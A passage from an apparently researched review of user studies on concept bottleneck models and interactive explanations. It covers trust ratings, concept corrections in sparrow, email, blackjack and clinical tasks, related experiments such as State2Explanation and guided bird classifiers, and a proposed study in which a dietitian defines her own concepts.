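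Overall trust, measured with an eight-statement questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups that had the model's help. The researchers then excluded people who never clicked. In both studies, the remaining people, who had changed concepts, agreed less than the label-only group with one of the statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for emails was 3.5 among people who had changed concepts and 4 in the label-only group. For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5.

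The statement was true for the items in the study, where the model was right 80% of the time and unaided participants were right 76% and 73% of the time. Seeing the model's mistakes may have led people to underrate it, and without feedback they could not find out how often its labels were right.

A further analysis of the sparrow data supports the same conclusion. When the model's label was correct but some of its displayed features were wrong, participants who could not change the features seemed more likely to reject the label. Each wrong feature lowered their odds of answering correctly by about 28%, although this trend was not significant by itself. Participants who could change the features did not show this trend, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). Correcting a wrong feature and seeing the label stay the same may have reassured them. This analysis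 was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong features.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) also connect trust with correct concepts. Their measure combines the model's accuracy, the share of concepts it leaves inactive for each image, and the share of active concepts that are really present. In a human study, this measure matched people's trust much more closely than standard measures did. They also found that CBMs often traded correct concepts for high accuracy. The CBM with the most accurate labels could therefore be one whose explanations people distrust.

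### Two related experiments

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether explanations make people better at a game. The 75 participants, in five groups, played three scored games alone, spent time with an expert program, then played three more alone. The program explained its moves to some groups. In Connect 4, for example, it might point out that a move takes the centre and makes three in a row. Participants who received such explanations improved significantly more than those who received none, or who saw only the move or its numerical value.

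In the other game, Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft by firing its engines many times in quick succession. Explanations that listed every reason for each firing did not help the game's 105 participants. Participants improved significantly only when the program left out the less urgent reasons and combined repeated steps, for example by advising them to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. Each group in both games had only 15 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

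The explanations came from a separate model rather than a CBM. This model matched each situation in the game with a written explanation, so the expert program did not choose its moves through those concepts. In Connect 4, the model picked the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, yet people who received its explanations improved about as much as those who received the correct ones. Das and colleagues measured how well people learned the game, which people can do from sensible advice without understanding the program that gives it.

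Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of control in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. Their bird classifier divides a photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches from similar training photographs. Some participants saw its prediction with the best-matching patches. Others could also choose which patches the classifier should use, such as those showing the beak, and see whether its answer changed. Both groups then accepted or rejected the original prediction, which was wrong half the time.

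The 18 participants were machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students, who made 1,400 decisions in total. Accuracy was 72.68% with the fixed explanation and 73.57% when people could direct the classifier's attention, a difference that was not statistically significant. With either version, people rejected only about 60% of the wrong predictions.

Participants seem to have treated an unchanged prediction as a sign that the classifier was right. When the original prediction was correct, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if it stayed the same after they moved the classifier's attention, compared with 75.2% if it changed. This misled them when the original prediction was wrong. They rejected it only 52.6% of the time if the classifier kept it, compared with 65.4% if the classifier switched to the right one. A CBM user who changes a concept and sees the label stay the same could make the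 same mistake.

People in this experiment behaved much like those in the sparrow study. Those who could control the classifier's attention accepted 87% of its correct predictions and rejected 59% of its wrong ones, while those who could change the sparrow concepts accepted 89% and rejected 60%. The sparrow group's overall accuracy was higher, at 83%, mainly because their model was right more often. If Nguyen and colleagues' participants had behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would have reached 81%, one percentage point more than by accepting every prediction. The two interfaces were very different, and the machine-learning experts were no better than the public at catching errors.

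### Why corrections helped with the sparrows

Bogani and colleagues suggest that CBMs help most when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to see, and people are willing to change them. The sparrow task fits this description better than the email task does, but the tasks also differed in how much a correction could achieve.

On test photographs of the two sparrows, the model was right 81.4% of the time with its own concept scores and 100% of the time with the dataset's concept values. Someone who corrected every concept would therefore always get the right species. This is unsurprising because the researchers had picked concepts whose recorded values differ between the two species. With the emails, using the dataset's concept values removed only about seven of the model's 77 errors. Most of the mislabelled emails would probably have kept their wrong label even after perfect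 corrections, so a participant could correctly mark a deadline the model had missed without fixing the label.

The results for blackjack were similar. The accurate model's concept scores were almost always right, so players had little to correct. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the player moved a slider only once and to within a tenth of either end. Corrections made up 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate model's scores, compared with 72 of 159 for the inaccurate model. Players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, but only with the inaccurate model.

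In most of the remaining changes, players were moving a slider to see what would happen, and they often made a correct score wrong on purpose. Furby and colleagues also found that the accurate model's suggestions got worse as players changed more concepts. Some of that decline may have come from this experimenting rather than from mistakes about the cards.

The clinicians' changes generally made the concept scores more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not use the concepts as the clinicians would. Its 22 concepts may also have left out something that mattered, or its scores may have carried information beyond the concepts themselves, which the corrections removed. Corrections did improve Koh and colleagues' knee model, but those corrections came from a dataset. A person has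 to find the scores that are both wrong and important.

### Concepts that people define themselves

In both CBM studies, the researchers chose the concepts. Two dermatologists had selected 48 clinical terms for the skin dataset, and Furby and colleagues kept the 22 that occurred at least 50 times. The Blackjack concepts followed from the rules of the game. Bogani and colleagues picked their six email concepts from a dataset's annotations and renamed them for clarity. The correct answers were also fixed in advance. A dietitian decides for herself what counts as healthy food, so even a perfect result in these studies would not show that she could make a classifier follow her definition.

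No published study appears to have asked non-experts to name the concepts in their own CBM, edit the model and check whether it then did what they meant. Several studies come close. Participants in Barker and colleagues' study chose concepts from a fixed list. The practitioners who tried Model Sketching wrote their own concepts but were experienced in machine learning. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study and in *Agile Deliberation* worked with labels, rules, prompts or written definitions instead of concept scores and weights.

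The closest evidence from ordinary users comes from editable profiles. According to Furby and colleagues, people who edited their concepts in Mysore and colleagues' recommender improved its accuracy by 20 to 47%. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) reports that edits to a similar profile improved searches for scientific papers. That evaluation relied on experts because a study with real users would have had to run much longer to collect enough searches that called for an edit.

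A study could test control directly by having a dietitian name her concepts, build a classifier for healthy food and label 200 new photographs. She would then ask for a specific change, such as no longer counting oven-baked fish in breadcrumbs as fried, and make the edit herself. Suppose 20 of the photographs show such fish and the model had labelled all 20 wrongly for that reason. If the edit corrects 15 of them but also changes the labels of nine of the other 180 photographs, it has made 75% of the changes she wanted and changed 5% of the other labels without being asked to. She would have to label the photographs again afterwards, in case her idea of healthy food had changed while she worked. She would also make the same change by rewriting a prompt, to show whether the concepts gave her any more control than the prompt did.
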